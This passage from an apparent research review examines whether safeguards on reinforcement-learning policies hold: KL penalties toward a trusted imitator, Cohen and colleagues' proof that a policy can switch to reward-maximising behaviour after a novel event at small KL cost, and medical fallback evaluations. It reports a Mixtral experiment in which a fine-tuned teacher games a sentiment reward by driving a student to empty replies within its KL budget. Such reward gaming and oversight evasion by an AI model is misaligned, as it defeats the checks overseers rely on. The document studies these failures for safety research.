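Neither study tested a policy trained with OSR, SCAS or another recovery method. However, an inverse model trained before a car's brakes wore down will still output the pedal pressure that worked before.

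The fine-tuning remedy required a million steps with faults in a simulator, and Ayabe and colleagues removed TD3+BC's imitation term to allow larger adjustments. They achieved a better balance between fault-free and worst-case scores by gradually changing how often faults occurred, based on the policy's performance. After three million steps, the policy scored 97.5 on Hopper without faults and 81.5 in the worst case. The faults stayed constant throughout each episode, so these results do not cover delayed commands or a motor that reaches its maximum output.

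### Harmful actions that stay close to an imitator

Another safeguard lets the policy pursue reward but penalises its KL divergence from a trusted policy. Developers use this method when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. If the trusted policy never takes a particular action, any policy that does has an infinite divergence, so even a weak penalty forbids that action.

The designer usually has only an imitation of the trusted policy. Suppose a driver never drives on the pavement, but the imitator does 1% of the time. Imitation training is meant to reduce the divergence of the driver from the imitator, which here is only $-\ln0.99\approx0.01$. A policy identical to the imitator receives no penalty, although its divergence from the driver is infinite.

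Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this problem persists even with an ideal Bayesian imitator and a large amount of data. The imitator gives every computer program that could predict the person's actions a prior weight of about $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the program's length in bits.

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted person well.
2. Write a slightly longer program that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then predicts actions that earn almost the highest possible reward.
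3. The two programs agree on all past data, so the data cannot show which is right.
4. If the longer program needs $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator must give at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total weight to programs of this kind.
5. After the event, the agent can adopt the high-reward behaviour at a total KL cost of at most $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

The extra instructions describe the reward, the event, a search procedure and a number related to the target reward, so the switch needs fewer instructions when the event is simple. More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly. The result is purely theoretical, because no computer can run the ideal imitator.

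They tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, as a student and a policy fine-tuned from it as a teacher. The teacher earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive a sentiment classifier judged the reply. The teacher's total KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) over an episode of 256 tokens (the pieces of text the model processes).

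With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 each. The teacher also removed blank lines to fit more replies into the episode. It used much of its budget at the start, because once the empty messages had begun, the original model predicted more of them, so continuing used few nats. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't always keep the student silent, but it still used almost the whole budget to push the student towards silence.

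GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat version's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat version's 85%. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes but kept the total budget fixed, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower. A small average divergence per token therefore doesn't show that the behaviour is similar.

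The experiment involved a harmless failure and few training runs, and it did not test the theory's assumption that high-reward behaviour is generally simple. But it shows the central mechanism, in which the policy is penalised once for entering an unusual pattern and the imitator then treats the pattern as normal.

The proposed remedy is an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability predicted by any of its plausible models of the trusted person. Suppose three models predict the following probabilities.

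| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0 |

The imitator brakes with probability 0.8, asks a person for help with probability 0.2 and never swerves. If the set of plausible models includes the true one, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would, so a KL penalty relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person.

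Requests for help become rarer over time, but they may never stop. The proof shows only that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum. A probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ satisfies this condition and would produce about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute the imitator, so the remedy has no experimental support. It also requires a person who can answer in time, and there may not be one when, for example, a cart is approaching a wall.

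The replies have been mostly informal. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that an agent able to extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards generalise further, since curing malaria may be clearly good even if it requires steps that no person would normally take. Another suggestion was to check whether behaviour looks normal at several scales, such as individual tokens and a summary of the whole conversation. This might catch the silent teacher, but nobody in the discussion tested it. In another thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter suspected that the penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrict long-term plans.

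*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give cautious estimates. With this model, the policy did better without the KL penalty, although the penalty improved the policy when the reward model was an ordinary learned one. This suggests that the penalty partly compensates for errors in the reward, but doesn't show that a cautious reward model would remain reliable in entirely new situations.

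Imitation without reward-seeking may be less risky. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. A cloned fallback can still make ordinary mistakes, but it does not search for actions that the imitator has failed to rule out.

### When nobody can test the safeguard first

Engineers can test a fallback by pushing a simulated robot off course, but doctors cannot make a patient unstable to see whether an algorithm recovers. Medical studies therefore rely on old records or simulators, and both are least reliable in the situations where a fallback is most needed.

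Tumay and colleagues studied heart pumps that support patients whose own hearts are too weak. Clinicians wean a patient by gradually lowering the pump level. Their data cover 379 patients for an average of 65.5 hours each, but include few records of unstable patients at low pump levels. An algorithm that lowers the pump level too soon would put patients in this rarely recorded situation.

The team trained a digital twin, a neural network that predicts how a patient's condition will change over the next hour at a given pump level. They scored policies by running them in the twin for six simulated hours. The three scores below measure physical condition, abrupt pump changes, and reductions in pump level while the patient is stable.

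| Policy | Physical condition (higher is better) | Abrupt changes (lower is better) | Weaning (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' logged actions | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Cloned policy | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| SVR, an earlier offline method | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

CORMPO kept the simulated patients in better condition than the other policies did. But in the paper's notation, the same digital twin is used for training and evaluation. If the twin wrongly predicts that unstable patients tolerate a low pump level, CORMPO can learn to exploit the error and still score well in evaluation.

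The comparison with clinicians is also unfair. The clinicians chose their actions for real patients, using information about surgery and drugs that the twin does not include. The evaluation applies those actions to a simulated patient whose condition may have developed differently. Unlike CORMPO, which reacts every hour, the clinicians cannot react to the difference.

CORMPO's performance guarantee assumes that the twin's errors stay below a limit that depends on data density. Records of clinicians' decisions can test this assumption only where the log has data. The team designed the clinical scores themselves and left a review by intensive-care doctors to future work. Abiomed, a maker of heart pumps, partly funded the study.

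The results can show that CORMPO optimises its chosen measures in this twin and makes fewer abrupt changes than its competitors, but not that it would help patients.

Wanjari evaluated Geo-IQL without a simulator, using hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

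| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in a patient's last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| Agreement on extreme treatments | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Estimated gain in Q-value over clinicians | −0.0169 | 0.0138 |

Three of these measures record only how closely actions match those of clinicians. The last few steps include some from patients who died, so agreement there can mean repeating a treatment that failed.

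The same learned Q-function is used to guide the policy and to evaluate it, so the positive gain in Q-value may not mean, as the paper interprets it, that the policy made better decisions than the clinicians. In the first cart example, swerving would show a gain of 4 on this measure, although it actually loses 8. Geo-IQL's penalties also lower the reward for rare treatments before training, so its values are not on the same scale as IQL's. A policy can gain on this measure simply by replacing a clinician's unusual treatment with a common one.

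The study therefore shows how closely the policy follows past treatment and where its value estimates favour a different treatment. It does not estimate how many patients would survive under the policy.

Importance sampling reweights logged outcomes, so it needs no simulator, but on long tasks few records match all of the new policy's decisions. Suppose the new policy always chooses an action that clinicians chose half the time. Over six decisions, it matches one record in 64, and each match gets a weight of 64. If clinicians chose the action only one time in ten, it matches one record in a million. Tumay and colleagues rejected the method partly for this reason and partly because they would have had to estimate the clinicians' policy first.

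Even a trial with real outcomes would need many cases to reveal rare failures. The heart-pump study set aside about 76 patients for testing. If a fallback handled one emergency for each of them without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.9% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 emergencies without a failure.

A hospital could first run the system silently, recording its recommendations while clinicians make every decision. This would show how often the system raises an alarm and whether the twin correctly predicts the effects of the clinicians' actions. But when the fallback recommends a different action, the hospital wouldn't learn how that action would have affected the patient.
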